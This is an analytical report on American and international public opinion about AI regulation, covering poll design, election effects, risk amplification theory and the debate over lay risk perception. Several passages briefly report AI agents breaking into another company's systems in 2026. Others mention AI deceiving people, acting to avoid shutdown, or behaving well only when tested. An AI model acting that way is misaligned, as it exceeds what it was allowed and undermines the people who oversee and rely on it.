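| Higher prices | no poll found | – | – | – |

There is less evidence from outside the United States. In the German telephone survey, about 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, but the wording included no cost. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment made people choose between safety and innovation. Respondents in Germany and Britain clearly preferred safety, but those in China showed almost no such preference, so the American answers may not hold everywhere.

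### Three answers about a ban

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the same people can seem strongly or weakly in favour of stopping advanced AI. The survey asked them to agree or disagree with one statement and to make two choices involving a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Question | For stopping | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company should build smarter-than-human AI before showing that it can control it | 82% agree | 8% disagree | 10% |
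| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban | 17% no regulation | 20% |
| A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban | 66% standards | 13% |

A campaigner for a ban could cite the 82% of voters who want to stop companies from building superhuman AI, and an industry lobbyist could cite the mere 21% who want a ban. These policies differ somewhat, since the statement in the first row is about AI smarter than humans and the ban covers anything stronger than current systems. But the second and third rows describe the same ban, and support for it falls from 63% to 21% when standards are offered as an alternative. At least two thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

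These answers can be consistent, because someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would give them. The standards were also an attractive alternative, since they would require guardrails to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control. A voter could reasonably think that they offered most of the benefit of a ban with fewer drawbacks. The survey didn't cover the technical question of whether any standard could guarantee such protection.

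The institute found the same pattern with data centres. Voters preferred banning them locally to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems were subject to safety rules and other guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centre.

A survey for the Future of Life Institute also found a majority against building superhuman AI under current conditions. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), classes 64% as "not bought in". This group includes the 30% of respondents who thought companies should never develop superhuman AI. The other 34% or so would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted development to follow normal business processes or go as fast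 as possible. So although 64% oppose superhuman AI for now, about half of them might accept it later.

### Who paid and who answered

Several of these sponsors want more regulation. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and has since campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent but advocates policies to reduce extreme risks from AI. Navigator Research conducts polls to help progressives with their messaging. Quinnipiac, Gallup, Reuters and the television networks don't campaign on the issue. SCSP, which paid for the Gallup survey, has more reason than most to worry about losing to China.

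Campaigning sponsors' polls don't show higher support for caution than other polls, as they should if the sponsors were using biased questions to get the answers they wanted. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found between 59% and 78% in favour, and Bryson Gillette found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Fox all found 80% or more for caution in their trade-off questions. The questions differ too much for a clean comparison, but it is hard to argue that advocacy polling produced the majority for caution.

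Sponsors can still influence what readers remember by choosing which results to put first. The AI Policy Institute opens its report with the 86% of respondents who want a guaranteed off switch. That question included no cost and no explanation of how the switch would work, so it is less useful for judging how firm support is than the institute's question asking people to choose between standards and a ban.

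The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. In October and November 2026, Hart Research polled 3,011 likely voters in Democratic presidential primaries in six states. According to Segye Ilbo (2026), a South Korean newspaper, 88% wanted the party's candidate to promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office. The organisers of a Democratic gathering hosted by a group that supports regulation presented the results. The figure may be correct for those voters, but they don't represent Americans in general.

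The AI Policy Institute also used opt-in web panels, which may explain an odd result about age. Only 41% of its respondents aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times reported that in AP-NORC's probability sample, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about the speed of AI development. The two polls asked different questions, and young people could find AI exciting and still think it is moving too fast. But opt-in panels have produced misleading results about young adults before, as with the poll on Holocaust denial. Careless young respondents would pull lopsided results towards an even split, which could have made young people look less worried than they are.

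### Agreeing, misunderstanding and not knowing

People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raises some of the highest figures. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements about keeping AI under control got between 82% and 86%, while its forced choices about oversight, where nobody could simply agree, got between 62% and 78%. This tendency can't explain the whole difference, because people could also say yes to single proposals such as mandatory safety testing before release, and these got only 59% to 71%. Some of the control statements are also easier to support, since few voters would object to an off switch.

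The problem is clearer in the Bryson Gillette survey, because respondents could support several rival approaches at once. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and just under two thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Regulating AI like software had more support than the pause. More than a third of respondents must therefore have supported both heavy regulation and regulating AI like software, although software companies can usually release a product without anyone's approval. Perhaps these people wanted some kind of regulation and said yes to each version they saw.

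Few people have thought much about terms like "superintelligence", so Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking about it. The description listed things such a system could do, including outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI, and said that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Giving a description is fairer than leaving the term undefined, but the answers then show what people think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they thought before it.

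Even with the briefing, some respondents seem to have misread the questions. When asked whether possible human extinction was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. It is unlikely that nearly a quarter of Americans consider extinction a poor argument. Some may have chosen a "bad reason" answer to say that extinction would be very bad. For each of the six risks, 61% to 66% of respondents called it a good reason and 22% to 24% a bad one. Such similar responses would be expected if many people were confused by the scale. If so, the survey understates how much people care about these risks.

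"Don't know" options lower apparent support but can leave the balance of opinion unchanged. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of people thought slowing AI would be good, and about a third had no view. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted to slow down or stop, and only 4% gave no answer. Among people who gave a view, support was nearly the same, at 81% (55 of 68) in the first poll and 80% in the second. Still, a campaign could win over the third without a view to either side.

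### Steady majorities and changing minds

Majorities have continued to favor caution through more than two years of fast progress in AI. In 2024, TIME reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which most voters of both parties rejected trying to beat China by racing ahead without rules. In March 2025, Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and it found one again in April 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

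Where pollsters repeated a question, concern has mostly risen. Support for more regulation in Navigator's polling rose six points from December 2025, to 66%. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of people telling Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026. That share had not risen further by September, when it was 53%, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems since the March poll. Perhaps people who heard the news already had a low opinion of AI, or didn't see what the break-in had to do with their daily lives.

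Stable poll totals don't prove that individuals have stable opinions. If everyone had an 80% chance of choosing safety in each poll, regardless of their earlier answers, every poll would show about 80% for safety. But if pollsters asked the same people twice, only 64% would choose safety both times (0.8 × 0.8), and 32% would switch. Researchers would need to ask the same people again to tell firm opinions from random answers, and the polls compared here mostly report totals.

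### How much a campaign could change

There are good reasons to think the support is shallow. Most respondents have never had to give up anything for AI safety, and the downsides of regulation in the survey questions are vague. The majority for a ban disappears when voters can choose standards instead. In a real political debate, opponents would also point to downsides that people mind more than slower AI development, such as a delayed treatment for a sick relative or a local employer moving abroad. In Horowitz's experiment, Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons after reading why the weapons might be needed, and the same could happen with AI in general.

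Most people who gave up on a ban moved to mandatory standards rather than to leaving companies alone. No regulation got 8% when the alternative was standards and 17% when it was a ban. In every question that stated a cost and had published percentages, the cautious option won by a wide margin. Voters seem firm that somebody should restrain AI companies but much less firm about how. A campaign for one particular law could therefore lose support quickly, while a campaign against all regulation would start with very little support.

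Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to support strong regulation. This seems to count against the idea that support comes from ignorance, but the quiz may partly have measured worry about AI. Respondents got credit for saying that AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and someone who already thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to say so.

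Agreement between the parties is better evidence that support is firm. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The AI Policy Institute found that the share preferring standards to no regulation differed by only five points between the parties (82% and 77%). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also found in 2026 that AI divided the parties much less than most other issues did.

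The parties agree less about slowing down. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Republicans may also have become less willing to accept the downsides of regulation. In 2025, Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in every party group. In 2026, when it asked about losing the lead to China, it reported only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The 2026 question included a more serious downside, so opinion may not have changed.

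President Trump's opposition to a slowdown could widen the gap between the parties if Republican voters follow him. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Hendrix gives party figures for three polls from September and early October, which show gaps of 22 to 27 points. Other pollsters ran those polls and asked different questions, so repeating the Fox question would better show whether the parties are moving apart.

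## How public concern reaches lawmakers and where it stalls

Even firm public support for restraining AI companies has to go through several steps to become law. People have to care enough for it to affect how they vote, donate or spend their free time. Politicians have to feel that concern as pressure, whether from a campaign group, a donor or an opponent in the next election. A legislator then has to write a bill that survives committees, lobbying and a possible veto. Concern about AI in general has mostly stalled because voters give it low priority, while concern about data centres got much further in 2026.

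### Why a majority can lose

Salience, an issue's rank among the things people care about when they vote or act, can matter more than the size of the majority. Suppose that 80% of the voters in a district want safety rules for AI and 20% don't. If the issue decides the vote of one supporter in a hundred, a politician who opposes the rules loses 0.8% of the electorate. If it decides the vote of one opponent in ten, a politician who backs the rules loses 2%. The politician is therefore safer siding with the minority, or saying something vague and doing nothing.

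Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite research by the political scientist Jason Barabas for the view that elites and institutions mainly determine policy on issues that get little public attention. They expected the technology lobby and the Trump administration to produce policies favouring rapid AI development unless large numbers of people mobilised.

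*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, used the preferences of different groups to predict which policies the United States adopted. The coefficients were 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups, as quoted in the comments on an online essay called *Our current big stupid*. These figures seem to show that ordinary people have almost no influence on any issue, but the three groups' preferences together explained only 7% of the variation in outcomes. Spencer Greenberg, a podcast host, concluded that the study had failed to explain why policies pass.

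That goes a bit too far. Suppose half of all policies have elite support, which raises a policy's chance of passing from 20% to 45%. Elite support would then more than double the chance of passing, yet explain only about 7% of the variation, because many supported policies would still fail. Another commenter raised the more serious objection that interest groups may back policies that are already winning. The study also pooled many kinds of issues, so it can't show what happens when voters care a great deal about one of them.

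### Where AI ranked in 2025

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy organisation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In the foundation's survey and others, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. People can hold both views, so their concern may not lead them to raise AI with political candidates.

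Trippenbach and colleagues argue that advocates should talk less about extinction and more about harms people can picture in their own lives. They give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They also engage more with information that relates to their own experience, and an AI takeover is outside that experience. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits on AI risk, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

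To test the argument, they asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. The simplest way to score such answers is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

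Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the lowest or second-lowest theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The sample was large enough, but only three messages represented each theme. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, and different wording might also have helped existential risk. The method only compares messages, so the extinction messages could have moved many people and still come last. Choosing a message on a screen is also very different from calling a senator. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought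 retraining was their own responsibility. The best-scoring theme may therefore put less pressure on lawmakers than one would expect from its score.

The explanation based on death is the weakest of the three. The news story that sent people searching for AI regulation was about a death, and messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about death, scored better than messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion, to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. That explanation supports their point about personal experience, but the film's success is hard to reconcile with the claim that people shut out messages about death.

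Their strategy also assumes that concern about everyday harms will create demand for rules that reduce catastrophic ones. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children may be satisfied by an age limit. The 2026 campaign against data centres suggests what concrete concern can achieve and how narrow its aims can be.

### What voters cared about in 2026

AI had not become a leading issue by the November 2026 midterms. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, before the election, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their choice. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in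 which the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI.

Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults in April 2026 how afraid they were of many things. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article in the Greek outlet Gazzetta, reported that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, the third most common fear. Harm from AI to the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. According to the headline, AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but this was also the first year the survey asked specifically about such concerns, so the ranking can't show a rise. Respondents also rated each fear separately, so the results don't show whether people who fear AI would put it ahead of issues such as petrol prices when they vote.

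Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, were a much stronger issue. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Strong opponents are the most likely to attend a council meeting. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll from a year later, in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

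This doesn't contradict the other polls. A voter can have several major factors in their vote but only one most important issue, and a question that mentions data centres prompts people to think of them. AI can therefore influence elections without ranking near the top of a list of voters' most important issues.

### What the midterms can show

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, name two Democrats who campaigned on it: Gina Hinojosa, who beat the incumbent Republican governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who beat an incumbent Republican senator in Ohio.

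The results are limited evidence that opposition to data centres won elections, because Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted for their party. The issue may have decided some close races, but the overall result doesn't show how many of these candidates would have won without it.

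The same caution applies to the defeat of the industry's money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, an American news outlet, of the two biggest AI super PAC networks. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, opposes strict rules, while the other, Public First, supports them and has ties to the AI company Anthropic. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. According to The Intercept, they cut back once the public's mood became clear.

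A newer group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, but many Republicans without such backing lost too. The article quotes Public First calling the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though Public First has an interest in making it look as if AI money hurts candidates.

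Money seems to have worked better earlier in the year, when fewer people were voting. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost a House primary after the industry spent heavily against him. One primary isn't enough to show that the money caused his defeat, but other legislators may avoid sponsoring such a law anyway. The threat of similar spending can stop a bill before anyone writes it, and that wouldn't show up in polls or election results.

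Local votes are the clearest sign of public opinion turning directly into rules. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) reports that most ballot measures to restrict data centres passed. The libertarian institute opposes such restrictions, so it has no reason to exaggerate their success. It notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some banned data centres outright while others only added a zoning or approval step. Places where people had already organised against a data centre were also more likely to hold a vote, so the results don't represent the country as a whole.

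Governors responded as well. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) says that Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania went from generally supporting data centres to restricting them by executive order, after his Republican opponent called him too favourable to technology firms. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott endorsed an audit of data centre development but still lost to Hinojosa. Every step is visible in these cases. Many people shared an opinion and felt strongly about it, an opponent was ready to exploit it, and policy changed.

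However, earlier CBS polling traced opposition to data centres to worries about the environment and local resources, so most of it did not come from the intuition that a machine able to outwit people is dangerous. People who think AI does more harm than good were more opposed to having a data centre nearby, so general unease about AI plays some part. But moving a data centre to the next county satisfies the neighbours without changing the AI that runs inside it.

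The new Congress may take up AI more broadly. Miller and colleagues quote Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, as saying that the Democratic majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Hearings can draw attention to an issue without the president's agreement, but passing a law usually requires it because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

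### How an event grows or shrinks

Public attention to a risk often rises after an event, but some disasters change nothing and some minor accidents change a whole industry. Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain the difference with a framework called the social amplification of risk. They compare society to a stereo receiver, which strengthens or weakens a signal on its way to the listener. The signal is information about an event, and it passes through "stations" that include scientists, news media, public agencies, campaign groups and friends.

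Each station selects part of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a new version. A claim becomes more believable when several sources repeat it. A respected source can make up for thin evidence, at least for a while. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols, such as a reference to "big business", may be the most powerful way to change the message.

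The public's response can then lead to protests, falling property values, lawsuits, new regulation and distrust of similar technologies. The Three Mile Island accident devastated the company that owned the plant, reduced reactor operation worldwide, and may have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

Stations can also weaken a signal, which the framework calls attenuation. The public showed little interest in indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, although all three were well-documented causes of death. Sometimes experts start the filtering. In 1984, when the public was very worried about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol also put a significant amount of the chemical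 into the air. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the air.

The framework is better at describing what happened than at predicting it. It can explain a strong public reaction as amplification by the stations and a weak one as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues accepted that it was not yet a full theory and that its predictive power was untested. They also denied that there is any "true" risk separate from social response, which leaves the baseline for amplification unclear. In practice, their examples use expert assessments.

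### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in one of several such incidents that year. In theory, such an event should alarm people. In the study of imaginary accidents by Slovic and colleagues, people took small accidents most seriously as warnings when the technology was both dreaded and poorly understood. A break-in by one agent also suggests that other agents built in a similar way might do the same.

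Polls that asked the same question before and after July give mixed results. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September. With about 1,200 people in each sample, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so there may have been a small rise or fall. Support for more regulation rose in Navigator's polling, but over ten months that also included a long argument about data centres. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

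None of these questions was about AI systems acting outside their owners' control, so they can't show whether the incidents changed people's minds about that. That would take a poll that asked about loss of control shortly before July and again soon afterwards, preferably of the same people. Chapman's survey finished before the break-in, so it will offer a partial comparison if it repeats its questions, but a year of other news will have intervened. For now, the polls are better evidence against a huge shift in general attitudes than against a moderate increase in fear of rogue agents.

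The framework suggests why the signal from the break-in may have weakened before it reached the public. Nobody died, the damage was hard to photograph, most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face, and reporters first had to explain what an AI agent is. By contrast, coverage of Three Mile Island could show cooling towers and frightened families leaving their homes, and any parent could understand the story of Adam Raine and his grieving family.

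Even very strong public concern fades. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem. By August 2026 fewer than 1% did. The airport security agency that Congress created in November 2001 still exists. An event that draws intense attention for only a few months can therefore have a lasting effect on policy, provided that somebody has a proposal ready.

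*Our current big stupid* argues that a moment may come when 40% of people realise that AI could take over, perhaps because jobs are disappearing every month, and that those who want to stop dangerous AI have no plan for it. The essay suggests working out how governments could control the manufacture of advanced chips, much as they control uranium enrichment. One commenter replied that people who share a worry could still split along party lines, as they did over COVID-19. Another thought that any ban would only delay the technology. Preparing still makes sense despite these objections, because a government under pressure will probably do something, and it is more likely to adopt a bad plan if nobody has worked on a good one.

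### Who shaped the laws and the talks

California's law on advanced AI shows that majority support does not always decide the outcome. In 2024, polls commissioned by supporters of a stricter bill found that most Californians favoured it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then asked a group of academics for advice. The law he signed in September 2025 drew on their work and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. Public support may have made it safe for legislators to try again, but experts and companies had more visible influence on the law's content.

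New York's law followed a similar course. The legislature passed a bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Industry opposition and the desire for consistent state rules explain those changes better than any shift in public opinion. Illinois addressed a more concrete harm in 2025 by barring companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Trippenbach and colleagues would recommend this kind of issue, and parents could easily understand it. But the law also had the support of the state's association of social workers, and therapists have relevant expertise as well as a livelihood to protect.

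The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it is more a promise by the companies than a regulation. It came after the summer's break-ins and about a month before an election in which AI was unpopular, so public concern may have encouraged both sides to sign an agreement. The accord's voluntary form is evidence against that influence, because most voters told pollsters they wanted required standards, while companies generally prefer commitments they can interpret themselves. An accord also lets a government show that it has acted without passing a law.

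Public opinion has the least visible influence on the talks about autonomous weapons. A week of negotiations in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so a proposal can fail even if three quarters of the members support it. The countries agreed only to work on possible rules until 2028, without deciding whether these would be binding.

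According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the Swiss diplomat who chaired the UN meeting called the two-year mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting off the problem. Russian objections over procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

Military interests seem to explain governments' positions on these weapons better than public opinion does. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, a narrow majority of Americans opposed using them, yet the United States resisted a treaty. Brazil was one of the few countries without a majority against them, yet it was one of the seven that formally proposed negotiations. Israel's position matches its polling better, since it also lacked a majority against them. Opinion may have changed since the survey, but an army that expects to lead in a weapon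 has little reason to give it up, and few voters choose a government for its position in disarmament talks.

### Whether society responds without being pushed

In late 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many people worried about AI had wrongly assumed "an inattentive humanity", a society that would barely notice the danger until too late. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had publicly warned of extinction, all while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. Barnett thought the timing showed that better language models had prompted this response more than any special effort by advocates.

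He expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI grew more powerful and people became more afraid of losing control of it. If substantial regulation was coming anyway, advocates could do more good by helping to design it well than by campaigning to alarm the public. He acknowledged that governments might still fail, for instance because the technical problem was too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve.

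Critics replied that advocates deserved much of the credit for the events Barnett listed. Several of those events, including the statement on extinction, were themselves advocacy, so it is hard to say what would have happened "by default". Barnett saw little value in predicting a world without advocacy, since it was certain to continue. Others found the summit's declaration vague, or thought that officials would deal with visible problems and miss subtler ones, such as a system that behaves well only while being tested. One critic doubted that the trend would continue without further pressure.

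Barnett and a critic also disagreed about salience. When the critic proposed forecasting whether 10% of Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028, Barnett answered that rules could be strict even if fewer did. Aircraft maintenance supports his point, since its rules are very strict even though few people base their votes on it. But those rules grew out of a long series of crashes, and airlines also lose money when passengers are afraid to fly.

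The record since then supports part of Barnett's argument, since society has clearly noticed. States have passed laws, candidates have won after campaigning against AI companies, and even a president opposed to slowing AI down has presided over a safety accord. The steady tightening of regulation he predicted is harder to find in Washington, where President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the accord that followed the break-ins was voluntary. Barnett could fairly reply that his forecast was about the long run.

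The strongest public response was opposition to data centres, which seems to have been driven more by concern about electricity bills and local resources than by campaigns about extinction. This fits his view that people react to a technology on their own as it starts to affect them. It fits his critics' view at least as well, because people demanded rules about data centres, the part of AI they could see.

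## Whether lay intuitions lead to good precaution

The campaign against data centres shows that public concern can produce rules, but popular rules don't always make people safer. Lay intuitions lead to good precaution only if people identify the right danger, give it roughly the right weight, and favour a rule that reduces it. With radon, for example, a person might never have heard of the danger, might underestimate it by assuming that it only gets into other people's houses, or might respond by buying an air freshener, which doesn't remove it.

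### Paying to avoid a shock

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, lay people often focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He argues that they then demand costly rules against unlikely dangers.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. Participants imagined that they were about to take part in a study that might cost them $20 or might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They said how much they would pay to get out of it. These are the median answers:

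| Chance of the bad outcome | Losing $20 | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People considered the odds when they faced losing $20, but mostly ignored them when they faced an electric shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a near-certain one. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. The shocks and payments were hypothetical, so people might behave differently with their own money.

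Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease. These are the average answers:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

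When the risk was ten times as high, students were willing to pay 2.7 times as much to remove it after the plain description and 1.8 times as much after the gruesome one. The difference was in the direction Sunstein had predicted, but it was not statistically significant. The highest answer option was "$800 or more", so the survey could not record a tenfold increase from anyone who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk.

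People respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even without strong emotion. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay about the same to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10 million. The evidence that emotion makes people even less sensitive to probability is thinner, but it goes beyond the shock experiment. In another study he describes, people felt much more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by radon when the stated risk was identical. The difference in perceived threat was almost as large as the effect of making a risk 4,000 times greater.

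Some apparent mistakes of this kind may be reasonable. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave New Jersey residents invented news stories about leaking barrels of chemicals. In one version, an official handed out a list of the chemicals, and in the other he refused to name them because residents "probably wouldn't understand them". Readers of the second version thought the risk was greater, although the researchers had meant to keep the information about risk the same. But the official's refusal gave readers a reason to suspect the chemicals were dangerous. Readers' judgments are harder to defend in a later experiment in the same paper, where the seriousness of a chemical spill had very little effect on how risky they thought it was.

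### Fears that spread and precautions that backfire

Sunstein also argues that people's fears reinforce each other. A frightening story gets people talking, and each person takes the others' worry as a sign that something must be wrong, so public fear can grow without any new evidence of danger. Discussing a remote risk tends to increase concern even when most of the discussion is reassuring. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, people who received conflicting reports from industry and government gave more weight to the alarming report, whichever side it came from.

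A fearful public may then ask for precautions that cause harm themselves. If a plane crash persuades people to drive long distances instead of flying, more of them will probably die on the road. Sunstein (2003) applies this point to the precautionary principle. He objects that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. He thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and miss others. For example, they may assume that nature is benign, or overlook a rule's side effects elsewhere in the economy.

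His remedy is to give more power to expert agencies that are protected from political pressure and that compare costs with benefits. But he thinks these agencies should sometimes take fear into account. Fear is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions of their own, so a rule that calms them can be worth its cost even if the danger is small.

### Values or errors

In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that Sunstein had left out cultural cognition, the tendency to see risks in ways that fit and support one's values. A bias that everyone shares can't easily explain why Americans disagree about guns, climate change and nuclear power. If people's fears express their values, an agency that dismisses those fears as mistakes also dismisses their views about what kind of society to live in.

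Dan Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, gives the example of people who object to nuclear power because they think it is wrong to leave poisonous waste for future generations. An economist might answer by estimating the chance that those generations will find a solution, but this doesn't address the objection. Experts know more than other people about the size of a risk, but they have no special knowledge of which values the law should express.

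Kahan also disputes the idea that emotion merely stands in for information. In an experiment on nanotechnology, about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings mattered more among participants who knew more about the subject, and among those who received information during the study, than among the others. They should have mattered less if they only filled a gap in knowledge. Kahan accepts that one experiment doesn't settle the matter. He also points out that fears tend to spread only among people who share values, which one would not expect of a mass panic.

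In his rejoinder, *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) argued that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, meaning the limits on people's time, information and reasoning. He agreed that officials should respect values, but thought "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact" (quoted in Cultural Cognition Project, *Key Insight*, 2016). A voter who opposes reactors because of the waste is expressing a value, but one who opposes them because he thinks they can explode like atomic bombs is wrong about physics, and it is not unjust for officials to tell him so.

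*Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) answered that values also influence experts' assessments, so the two kinds of objection are hard to separate in practice. Kahan's research group then spent a decade testing whether hasty thinking causes the disagreements. In several surveys, the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If haste were the main cause, they should have been the least divided.

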